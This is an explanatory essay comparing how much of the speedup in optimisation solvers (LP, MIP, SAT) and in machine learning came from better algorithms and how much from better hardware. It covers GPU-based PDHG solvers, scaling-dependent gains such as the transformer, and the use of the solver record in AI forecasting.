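In most of the fields covered so far, hardware and algorithms contributed about equally to the speedup. If faster hardware helps produce better algorithms, that would help explain the similarity, but it would also mean that the log shares understate hardware's contribution.

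### Three explanations for the similar contributions

- Coincidence: researchers improve algorithms by thinking about problems, engineers improve computers separately, and the two rates happen to be close.
- Scale: some methods help only on large problems or fast computers, so each new generation of computers makes more of them worth using.
- Experiments: developers find out what works by running tests, and faster computers let them run more tests.

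Running the old and new programs on both an old and a new computer can partly separate these explanations. If scale is the reason, the new program's advantage should be larger on the new computer. Under the other two explanations, it should be about the same on both, because a good idea works on any computer once someone has found it. To tell coincidence from experiments, we have to check whether algorithms have historically stopped improving when computers did.

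Solving larger problems could even make the contributions of hardware and algorithms equal. Suppose an old method needs n² steps for a problem of size n, and a new one needs 1,000n. On a computer that can do a million steps in an hour, the new method can solve problems up to size 1,000 in that time, and at that size the old method is just as fast. On a computer 1,000 times faster, the new method can solve problems up to size one million in an hour. The old method would need 10^12 steps at that size, compared with 10^9 for the new one, so the algorithmic factor has risen from 1 to 1,000, the same as the hardware factor. This result depends on the formulas, and if the old method needed n³ steps, the algorithmic factor would grow by the square of the hardware factor.

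### Methods that needed bigger computers

The first commercially used branch-and-bound program ran in the 1960s on the IBM 7094, which had about 150 kilobytes of memory. The developers' machine had only tape for everything else, and tape is slow to read out of order. The program therefore followed each branch to the bottom before backing up, a search order that Bixby calls very inefficient. In the early 1970s, IBM's 360 series let developers try ideas that would have been unworkable before. The new programs could choose which branch to explore next and used results from earlier branches to estimate which variable to split on.

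SAT solvers show a similar effect. In the time leap test, the three new solvers ranked in opposite orders on the two computers. MapleSat19 was the best of them on the 2019 computer but the worst on the 1999 one, where it solved 77 problems to Glucose's 106. MapleSat19's 77 was only four more than Grasp, from 1996, solved on the same computer, and fewer than the 93 that siege, from 2003, solved on the 2019 one. The three new solvers solved similar numbers of problems on the 2019 computer, but the gap of 29 on the 1999 one is hard to dismiss.

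A likely reason is that developers tune a solver for the amount of computation a current machine can do within the time limit. If the old computer was 20 times slower, it could do in 900 seconds only what the new one does in 45. A technique that takes a minute to show a benefit on the new computer would therefore look useless on the old one. Fichte and colleagues also point out that developers write some solvers to exploit particular hardware features, such as the processor's fast cache memory.

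### Did algorithms slow down when hardware did?

The yearly rates of improvement from the main solver studies are:

| Period | Algorithms | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| LP, 1988–2004 | 66% | 59% |
| LP, 2001–2020 | 12% | 16% |
| MIP, 1991–2007 | 30% to 90% | about 45% |
| MIP, 2001–2020 | 22% | 16% |

The range for MIP in the earlier period comes from the direct and chained measurements of the same CPLEX versions.

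In LP, progress in algorithms and hardware slowed together. The doubling time for speed rose from 1.4 years to about 6 for algorithms, and from 1.5 years to between 4 and 5 for hardware. Both the scale explanation and the experiment explanation predict this.

Two overlapping periods are weak evidence, though, and the studies used different test problems and methods. Bixby compared one early method with the best of three later ones, while Koch and colleagues compared the best of several solvers at both ends. Progress in LP algorithms may also have slowed for reasons unrelated to hardware. Barrier methods and the improved dual simplex method brought large gains early in the first period, and nothing comparable followed.

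The longer history is evidence against a close link between faster hardware and better algorithms. Computers kept getting faster between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, but the leading LP solvers kept much the same basic form. Commercial MIP solvers stayed largely unchanged until the late 1990s.

New hardware was probably not the main reason MIP software improved sharply in 1998, because cutting planes and presolve had already worked on the computers of the 1980s. Bixby attributes the delay partly to the success of the 1970s programs, whose dominance led to stagnation. These programs were also closed systems, which researchers could not easily build into their own software. CPLEX helped to change this by offering its LP solver as a library that other programs could call.

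MIP algorithms have since improved faster than hardware. Most of the new techniques reduce the number of branches, and presolve and cutting planes can make branching unnecessary. Less branching saves time on any computer, including older ones.

### Extra cores

An old program automatically benefits from a higher clock speed and faster memory. It needs recompiling to use new processor instructions, and a substantial redesign to use several cores. By 2012, according to Bixby, individual processors were improving relatively little and most of the extra power came from additional cores.

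MIP solvers use extra cores mainly to process more branches at once, while better algorithms leave fewer branches to process. Koch and colleagues therefore describe the two kinds of progress as partly "non-synergistic", and add that this was different in the past. On four of the 13 hardest problems that only the new solvers could solve, a solver using one thread beat those using eight. Solving the first LP took up most of the running time on these problems, and until that was done there were no branches to divide among the cores.

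More cores can even slow a solver down. The software company GAMS reported in November 2026 that it runs two parallel solvers, SCIP-conc and ReXi, with only ten workers each. In experiments with the solvers' developers, adding workers did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

Extra cores help barrier methods more, but the final step, crossover, still runs mostly on one core. Crossover moves the solution to an exact corner. Suppose that on one core the barrier part takes 90 seconds and crossover takes 10. If eight cores make the barrier part eight times faster, the total falls from 100 seconds to about 21, and crossover's share rises from 10% to 47%.

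Part of the measured progress in algorithms comes from these extra cores, since the new solvers in the 2001–2020 comparison could use eight threads. Koch and colleagues do not report how much the extra threads contributed to the 50-fold algorithmic speedup for MIP. If they doubled the average speed, counting that gain as hardware would lower the algorithmic factor from 50 to 25 and raise the hardware factor from 20 to 40. Algorithms' share of the total speedup, on a log scale, would fall from 57% to 47%. In the extreme case, where the threads made every problem run eight times as fast, it would fall to 27%.

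### Linear programming on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simple cores that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once, while an ordinary processor (CPU) has fewer but more powerful cores. In 2020, none of the leading LP and MIP solvers used GPUs, as far as Koch and colleagues knew. Solvers work with matrices that are almost entirely zeros, and GPUs work best when most of the numbers are nonzero.

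The method that changed this is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which came from image processing. It keeps a plan and a price for each constraint, and adjusts them in turn. In the workshop from the beginning, where x is the number of tables and y the number of chairs, let u be the price of an hour of labour and v the price of a sheet of wood. With a step size of 0.1, the method first updates the plan:

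new x = max(0, x + 0.1 · (5 − 6u − v))

new y = max(0, y + 0.1 · (4 − 4u − 2v))

The plan therefore includes more of a product that earns more than its labour and wood cost at current prices, and less of one that earns less. The method then looks ahead by extending the change in the plan by the same amount again, to x′ = 2 · (new x) − x and y′ = 2 · (new y) − y. It raises the price of anything this extended plan would overuse and lowers the price of anything it would leave over:

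new u = max(0, u + 0.1 · (6x′ + 4y′ − 24))

new v = max(0, v + 0.1 · (x′ + 2y′ − 6))

If the workshop starts with no production and zero prices, each of the first four steps adds 0.5 tables and 0.4 chairs. In the fourth step, the extended plan has 2.5 tables and 2 chairs and would need 6.5 sheets of wood, so the price of wood rises to 0.05. In the next step, labour runs short too. The plan and prices then spiral towards the answer of 3 tables and 1.5 chairs, with prices of ¾ and ½. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) shows that a simpler method without the look-ahead spirals outwards.

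Near the answer, each turn of the spiral takes about 59 steps and brings the plan and prices only 1.4 times closer to it, so each further correct digit takes about 400 steps. The simplex method solved the whole problem in two steps.

PDLP, an LP solver that first appeared in 2021 and became part of Google's OR-Tools software a year later, makes PDHG practical with several improvements. One is to restart from the average of the points on one turn of the spiral. These points surround the answer, so their average is much closer to it than any of them is. In the workshop, the average is about 20 times closer than the point where the turn began, and restarting from it after every turn would cut the steps per digit from 400 to about 45.

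PDLP also rescales the problem. The workshop's labour constraint has larger coefficients than its wood constraint, which forces the method to take small steps. Scaling the two constraints to the same length would reduce the 400 steps to about 115, even without restarts. PDLP adjusts the step sizes as it runs and balances the steps in the plan against those in the prices. Lu and Yang report that plain PDHG solved 113 of 383 LPs to moderate accuracy within 100,000 steps, while the first version of PDLP solved 371, a gain that came entirely from better algorithms.

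### Why PDHG suits a GPU

Nearly all the work in a PDHG step is multiplying the constraint matrix by a list of numbers. A GPU can calculate many entries of the result at once, even if most of the matrix is zero. The simplex method has to finish one move before it can choose the next, so thousands of cores help it little.

Barrier methods fall in between. They factorize a sparse matrix at each step, which a GPU can speed up on some problems, but other parts of the calculation are sequential. Factorization also needs a lot of memory, and GPUs usually have less of it than large CPU-based computers. On the 383 LPs, Lu and Yang found that factorization typically took 481 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 1 megabyte for multiplication.

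Moving PDLP to a GPU required few changes to the method, and *cuPDLP.jl* (2023) describes the two main ones. The solver keeps the whole problem in the GPU's memory, because communication with the CPU is slow, and it uses a different test for when to restart, because the original could not run in parallel. Within five months, the solvers COPT, HiGHS and Xpress and the chipmaker NVIDIA had adopted the approach. Gurobi announced in October 2024 that it would follow.

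How much a GPU helps therefore depends on the method. *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* reports that PDHG steps on large LPs run roughly 40 times as fast on a recent GPU as on an eight-core CPU.

The tests in that 2026 paper used a modified version of Gurobi, so nearly all of this gain comes from hardware. The gain looks much smaller for barrier methods. According to NVIDIA, its GPU barrier solver was 8.8 times faster than an open-source CPU solver and 2 times faster than one commercial solver, but 1.5 times slower than another.

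### Are the GPU solvers faster?

The answer depends on the size of the problems and the accuracy required. Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, compared solvers on two sets of LPs, using 16 CPU cores or one NVIDIA H100 GPU. They gave every solver the same presolved problems and switched off the solvers' own presolve. cuPDLPx and H-PDLP are successors of the first GPU version of PDLP, and the tolerance is the relative error at which they stop:

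| Solver | Chip | 383 LPs from MIPLIB | 49 LPs from Mittelmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiGHS, dual simplex | CPU | 26.3 s | 1,549 s |
| Gurobi, dual simplex | CPU | 13.0 s | 485 s |
| Gurobi, barrier | CPU | 8.8 s | 50 s |
| PDLP | CPU | 24.2 s | 276 s |
| cuPDLPx, tolerance 10^−4 | GPU | 1.4 s | 7.0 s |
| cuPDLPx, tolerance 10^−8 | GPU | 3.6 s | 19.7 s |
| H-PDLP, tolerance 10^−4 | GPU | 1.1 s | 6.7 s |
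| H-PDLP, tolerance 10^−8 | GPU | 4.0 s | 22.3 s |

Even at the stricter tolerance, the GPU solvers were more than twice as fast as Gurobi's barrier method. Part of the gap exists because Gurobi failed on 4 of the 49 LPs, and each failure counted as 15,000 seconds. If those four had taken 100 seconds each, Gurobi's average would have been about 30 seconds instead of 50. Lu helped create PDLP, so he has an interest in the result.

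Rothberg (2026), in *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Rothberg works at Gurobi, which has an interest of its own. He ran PDHG on a GPU and Gurobi's barrier method on a 72-core CPU, with Gurobi's presolve, on 43 LPs. The last column gives the typical size of the largest error in a solution:

| Method | Relative time | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
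| PDHG, tolerance 10^−4 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| PDHG, tolerance 10^−6 | 2.29 | 0.0003 |
| PDHG, tolerance 10^−8 | 3.56 | 0.00001 |
| PDHG, then crossover | 2.84 | 0.0000000001 |
| Barrier | 1.16 | 0.00000001 |

In the workshop, an error of 0.05 could mean a plan that needs 24.05 hours of labour when only 24 are available. Some users would accept that, but the barrier method took only 16% longer and its error was five million times smaller. Barrier methods gain accuracy quickly once they are close to the answer, whereas PDHG keeps spiralling towards it. Rothberg concludes that PDHG has no significant advantage across a broad set of problems, even with loose tolerances, although it does clearly better on some.

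The two results are compatible. Rothberg's LPs took only a few seconds on average, which leaves little for a GPU to speed up, and Gurobi's presolve helps its own methods most. GPU solvers do best on very large problems. The LP zib03 took 139 days to solve in 2009 and later took 16.5 hours on 88 CPU cores. A GPU version of PDLP solves it in less than 15 minutes, according to figures from COPT that Lu and Yang cite. The GPU answer may be less accurate.

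Independent benchmarks also show a close contest between CPUs and GPUs. In a 2025 table by Mittelmann, COPT averaged 25.3 seconds over 65 LPs on a CPU and 21.2 on a GPU. By January 2026, according to *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, NVIDIA's cuOpt was the fastest at finding a solution within the tolerance, ahead of COPT on a GPU and COPT on a CPU. But no solver was fastest on every problem, and choosing the fastest one for each would have been about three times faster than using cuOpt for all of them. COPT on a CPU was the fastest at finding an exact corner. Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress are missing from these tables.

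### How a two-by-two test would divide the credit

Lu and Yang give enough timings to fill three cells of a two-by-two table. These are the average times for the 20 largest of the 383 LPs, at moderate accuracy and without presolve:

| | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| **Gurobi's barrier method** | 416 s | not measured |
| **PDLP** | 736 s | 111 s |

The total speedup from the old method on the CPU to the new method on the GPU is 3.7. If we change the method first, while still on the CPU, the solver becomes slower, with an algorithmic factor of 416/736 = 0.56. Moving to the GPU then makes it 6.6 times faster. The log share of algorithms is therefore log 0.56 / log 3.7, or about −43%, and the share of hardware is about 143%.

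If we change the hardware first, the old program still takes 416 seconds because it cannot use the GPU. The hardware factor is 1, and the switch to PDLP then gives the whole factor of 3.7, so the log share of algorithms is now 100%. Most solver studies use this order, since they run old programs on new computers.

On these problems, neither the GPU nor PDLP helps much alone, and the speedup comes from combining them. A barrier method rewritten for GPUs would make this result less extreme, but the conclusion would be similar if the gain were as modest as Rothberg expects. With Gurobi's presolve, however, the speedup disappears, as the barrier method takes 31 seconds and PDLP on the GPU takes 34.

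GPUs have also enabled further progress in algorithms. On the 383 LPs without presolve, the first GPU version of PDLP averaged 12.0 seconds at moderate accuracy, and H-PDLP averaged 1.9 seconds on the same type of GPU about three years later. That is a 6.3-fold speedup, or more than 80% a year. The rate is rough, because the average gives little weight to differences on easy problems, but it is higher than the 66% a year for LP algorithms between 1988 and 2004. This fits the scale explanation well, because developers had little reason to improve PDHG for LP until there was hardware on which it could compete.

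### Do faster computers help developers find better methods?

Developers need a lot of computing power to test solvers. Bixby compared twelve CPLEX versions on 1,892 models and allowed 30,000 seconds per run, so the test could have taken almost 22 years on a single computer. On a computer 400 times slower, which is roughly how much hardware improved over the period he studied, it could have taken more than 8,000 years.

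Such tests matter because researchers often can't predict from theory which ideas will work, as the long neglect of Gomory's cuts showed. Faster computers make such ideas quicker to test, though the main obstacle for Gomory's cuts may have been that few people thought they were worth testing.

A shortage of hardware can also limit research. Rothberg had 2,298 LPs but only one suitable GPU system, so he ran the LPs on a cluster of CPUs, where PDHG performs poorly. He could count the steps PDHG took on those problems but could not measure how fast a GPU would solve them. By contrast, the AI agents that improved SAT solvers in 2025 had 800 processor nodes for their tests.

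These cases make the experiment explanation plausible, but they do not show how much it contributes. Measuring that would require comparing similar groups of developers with different amounts of computing power. Solvers barely changed during long periods when computers improved, which suggests that computing power is not enough without people willing to try new methods.

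## What split has been measured in machine learning?

The split depends mostly on what counts as hardware. By one recent estimate, better algorithms make training AI models about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, algorithms account for 82% of the progress on a log scale if hardware means better chips, but only 53% if it means all the computing power used in training. Most of the growth in that computing power comes from higher spending. The solver studies counted only better chips as hardware. In machine learning, however, part of the algorithmic gain was available only because developers spent more.

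### Efficiency at a fixed score

A solver stops when it has a provably correct answer, so researchers can time it. Training a language model has no such end point, because more training usually makes the model a little better. Researchers therefore pick a score and compare how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in the training run) developers needed to reach it in different years. The score may be the share of correct answers on a test or the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If reaching the same score took 10^24 operations one year and 10^23 the next, algorithms became ten times more efficient.

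The best new model usually beats every old one, so researchers have to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. For this they use a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's loss to its training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with three times as many. This table shows how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match each result:

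| | Trained with 10^25 operations | Trained with 3 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 methods** | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| **2026 methods** | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

As with the four running times, the split depends on which comparison is used. Total progress is a factor of 10. At the larger scale, the new methods are 3.3 times more efficient, which gives algorithms a log share of 52%. At the smaller scale, they are 2.5 times more efficient, which gives a share of 40%. Davidson guesses that AI companies use the larger-scale comparison when they estimate their own progress.

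Counting operations instead of seconds leaves out some gains that a solver study would include. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions Flash Attention, which shortens training without changing the number of operations. But estimates for machine learning often include the effect of better training data, which has no counterpart in solvers.

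### Estimates from 2020 to 2024

In an early estimate published in 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. That is an efficiency gain of about 72% a year. If chips doubled in performance every two years, they improved 11-fold over the same period, and algorithms account for 61% of the combined gain on a log scale.

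According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found in 2022 that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition halved every 9 months, a gain of 2.5 times a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 8 and 1.4 times. The earlier result corresponds to a halving every 15 months, well inside that interval.

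For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues collected results from 230 systems in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of 2.8 times a year, and about 22,000 times over roughly a decade. Training compute grew by seven orders of magnitude in the same period, so the log share of algorithms was

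log 22,000 / log (22,000 × 10^7) = 38%

It would be 74% when measured against chips that doubled in performance every two years, a 32-fold gain in a decade. In a summary of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho concludes that algorithms improved faster for language models than in other software fields, but mattered less than the growth in compute.

Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results rather than retraining old models, and attributed to algorithms whatever improvement the extra compute and data did not explain. This method has the same weakness as the chess regressions, because compute and algorithms improved together. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the 22,000 by about a factor of ten. The 38% would then fall to 32%.

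### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9, because their effects overlapped. MIP researchers test solver techniques in much the same way and have found similar results.

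Some improvements were hard to test at this scale, so the researchers took estimates from other studies: a factor of about 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces, and 2 for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. This brought the total to 76, far short of 22,000.

Their explanation is that the most important improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Suppose the part of the loss that more training can remove is C^(−0.08) with an old method and C^(−0.10) with a new one, where C is training compute in some convenient unit. To match the new method, the old one needs C^1.25, so the efficiency gain is

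C^1.25 / C = C^0.25

This is 10 when C is 10^4 and 100 when C is 10^8, even though the new method is the same in both cases. Factoring showed the same pattern.

The main example in language models is the transformer, introduced in 2017. It compares all the pieces of a passage with one another at once, while its predecessor, the LSTM, reads them in order and updates a memory. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at a fairly easy target loss and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. The estimated gain was about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. For those of 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, it was 352-fold, even without later improvements to the transformer.

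The other scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between larger models and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting relatively little of any extra compute into data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. By 2023 this change accounted for a gain of about 3.7 times. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. Multiplying all the gains together gives roughly 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent gains account for 88% of the total.

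The figure of 352 is an extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It is also sensitive to how quickly the LSTM improves with compute. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might reduce the gap.

If the finding is right, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little without a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. The developer's methods appear to become 63% more efficient a year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore rejects the usual formula, in which capability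 is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them.

Davidson argues that the problem is smaller for companies that measure their progress every few months, because compute grows little between measurements. In the invented example above, holding compute fixed lowers the yearly gain only from 3.3 to 2.5. That example assumes a comparison with last year's methods, though, and the problem isn't reduced in long-run comparisons with the LSTM.

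### Current estimates

Ho and colleagues published a higher estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports their estimate as a factor of about six per year. They put the results of many tests on a single scale so they could compare models that were never run on the same test.

Other estimates range much more widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3. Their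 developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute, so any efficient successor makes progress look dramatic. Without those models, the commenter expects the method to give results similar to earlier work.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Models are now trained in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, yet their scores on the company's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. METR, an independent evaluator, found the opposite at OpenAI, where pretraining loss had been falling 4 to 10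 times faster since early 2026 without a comparable acceleration in capabilities.

Reinforcement learning also makes the split harder to measure, because it uses compute of its own and often produces models that reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to such models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, though the models use more compute per answer. Solver studies count all the time a program takes to produce an answer, but estimates based on training compute leave out the compute used to answer.

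In the newest statement, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, who also worked on the 2020 recipe, wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final training run.

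### Better chips and bigger budgets

Training compute can grow because each dollar buys more computing power or because developers spend more dollars. People often call both of these "hardware". The research group Epoch AI tracks them separately, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives these rates as of November 2026:

| | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
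| Cost of training | 3.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |

The three figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2. On a log scale, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* explains the last rate. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The average is almost the same over a longer period. NVIDIA's GB300, which began selling in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, or growth of about 49% a year over nine years.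 These figures use the peak performance on the chips' specification sheets, which real training runs do not reach.

Spending has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of running models for customers as well as training, but they show that little of the growth in computing power comes from better chips.

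### The log share, calculated twice

The table gives the log share of algorithms for each estimate, using a yearly hardware factor of 1.49 for better chips and 5 for total training compute:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly factor | Share against better chips | Share against training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 54% | 23% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 65% | 32% |
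| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 | 72% | 39% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 82% | 53% |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 87% | 63% |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | 91% | 72% |

The table is only a rough guide because the estimates cover different periods, but changing the definition of hardware moves the share by 19 to 33 percentage points in every row. With the sixfold estimate, a three-way split is 53% algorithms, about 36% spending and about 12% better chips.

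Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominate may be consistent with the estimated share of 53%, even though 53% is hardly domination. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心. If outsiders have also overestimated how fast training compute grows, they have underestimated algorithmic progress, because algorithms must account for the rest of the improvement in capabilities. Yearly factors of 6 for algorithms and 5 for compute give a total of 30. If compute really grew only threefold a year, algorithms would have to supply a factor of 10, and their share would rise to 68%.

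Solver studies mostly compare single computers and ignore how many computers companies buy, so better chips are the closer match to their hardware factor. If hardware is defined this way, the sixfold estimate attributes 82% of the progress in machine learning to algorithms, compared with 42% for LP and 57% for MIP between about 2001 and 2020.

But this comparison overstates the contribution of algorithms, because developers could get the full benefit of scale-dependent methods only by spending more. A rough correction is possible using figures from Gundlach and colleagues, who use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the compute of notable models. Counting back at that rate from 1.3 × 10^22 operations in 2023 gives about 2 × 10^15 for a typical model in 2012. If a developer's budget had stayed the same while chips doubled in performance every two years, the developer would have had about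 45 times as much compute by 2023, or roughly 10^17 operations.

The newer methods yield much smaller gains at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22. Interpolating between the two on a log scale gives about 46-fold at 10^17. For a developer with a constant budget, algorithms and chips would then each have a log share of about 50%, whereas the factor of 3,360 implies 68% for algorithms. The interpolation is crude, and it covers only methods introduced by 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of gains.

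## Should machine learning be expected to show the same balance as solvers?

The solver record is a good reason to expect both algorithms and hardware to matter a great deal in machine learning, but a poor basis for predicting the size of each contribution. Someone who assumed in 2013 that algorithms would contribute about as much as better chips would have underestimated the algorithmic gain in language models by a factor of at least 75 by 2023.

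### The argument and who uses it

The argument treats solvers and similar fields as a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that people use to predict a new one:

- In the fields where researchers have measured it, algorithms supplied roughly half of the progress on a log scale.
- Machine learning resembles those fields in the ways that matter.
- Algorithms should therefore supply roughly half of the progress in machine learning too.

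Most people who use the record claim less than this. Grace collected the 2013 data to learn what might follow human-level AI. If algorithms reliably became twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, might take about that long. But Grace warned that past rates "are not necessarily strong indicators" for that period, because AI systems might be more productive researchers than people and would probably attract more investment.

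Christiano offered the prize for a chess experiment to learn "how easy it is to improve algorithms and software". In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* he concedes that chess is not the most relevant field and says he chose it for its long history and consistent measure of performance. He mainly wants to know how much AI would improve if AI systems greatly increased the research going into it. If doubling the research doubles performance in several fields, he would take that as evidence about neural networks, but if such returns are rare, he would doubt that they could last in neural networks.

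Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress from trends in computing power, notes that hardware and algorithms have contributed similar amounts to progress in MIP, SAT and chess, and asks why. If algorithms improve because bigger computers make new methods worthwhile or experiments cheaper, a forecast of computing power already captures much of the algorithmic progress, but if the similarity is a coincidence, algorithmic progress has to be forecast separately.

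### Is "half" a stable finding?

The shares in solver studies do cluster around half. They range from 42% to 54% for LP and from 41% to 63% for MIP, depending on the period and the method. But a log share makes very different speedups look alike. If hardware became 1,000 times faster, the share of algorithms would be:

| Algorithmic factor | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 40% |
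| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 57% |
| 1 million | 67% |
| 1 billion | 75% |

"Roughly half" therefore covers everything from a 100-fold to a 10,000-fold speedup. Almost any field in which algorithms improved by a few orders of magnitude will fall in this range, so the agreement between fields is less remarkable than it looks. The agreement was not guaranteed, though, since nearly half of the textbook algorithms in Sherry and Thompson's survey barely improved and would have a share close to zero.

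The split between hardware and algorithms also varies widely within a field. With the usual hardware factor of 20, algorithms account for 57% of the speedup for MIP as a whole, but about 14% on the instance nw04 and 72% on neos-1171737.

In other fields, algorithms' share of progress can be much further from half. In an online discussion of Grace's report, one commenter cites a presentation on verifiable computation, which lets a user check a computer's calculation without repeating it. According to the presentation, methods had improved by 20 orders of magnitude in three years. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, algorithms account for 98% of that progress. Another commenter found that, on the same hardware, a 2012 version of Chrome ran a JavaScript test 134 times faster than the first version of Firefox from 2002. Under the same assumption about hardware speed, algorithms' share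 for browsers is 59%. A third commenter thought that the report mostly covered the fields with the most accessible data.

Christiano says he knows of very few such enormous jumps on problems that anyone cared about at the time, and that people usually found the breakthrough before the problem mattered. Verifiable computation may fit this pattern, since a method that is 10^20 times too slow has no users. If he is right, these extreme cases are weak evidence about machine learning, which already has more than a billion users.

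### Is machine learning similar enough?

A commenter on Christiano's post objects that the source of improvement varies by problem, from almost entirely software to almost entirely hardware. Choosing chess because it is easy to measure gives no reason to expect AI to fall at the same point in that range. The smooth record of chess may even reflect selection, because a field with one huge breakthrough would not have a smooth record.

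Christiano replies that all fields differ, which is a reason to look at several of them. He would bet on a forecaster who had studied many fields over one who dismissed each as untypical. He also asks whether the critic thinks chess is also no guide to SAT or factoring. This is a fair defence of using evidence from other fields when nothing better exists, but it is less persuasive now that researchers have measured machine learning directly.

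#### Specialists and pioneers

A reader of Grace's survey raised a different objection on a forum, suggesting that younger fields of computer science might be a better guide to AI. In the reader's view, hundreds of specialists refine solutions to very specific problems in SAT, factoring and scheduling, whereas in AI a few creative people find a better way to frame the problem, and a fairly simple new design then brings a lot of progress.

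Christiano has answered a similar point by saying that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks". He thinks the main advantage of chess is clean data. Its measure of performance has stayed the same, while researchers in image recognition keep moving to harder tasks. SAT is in between, because the results depend on which formulas researchers choose.

Later evidence gives each side some support. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gain in language models to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. That looks more like the work of pioneers than many small tricks. But solvers had pioneers too, since clause learning transformed SAT around 2000 and a new use of an old method, dual simplex, made a large difference to LP.

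SAT is also less narrow than the objection suggests. A commenter on Grace's report recalls that researchers in AI planning once gained an order of magnitude in speed by translating their problems into SAT, and that specialized planning programs caught up within a year.

#### Faster answers and new abilities

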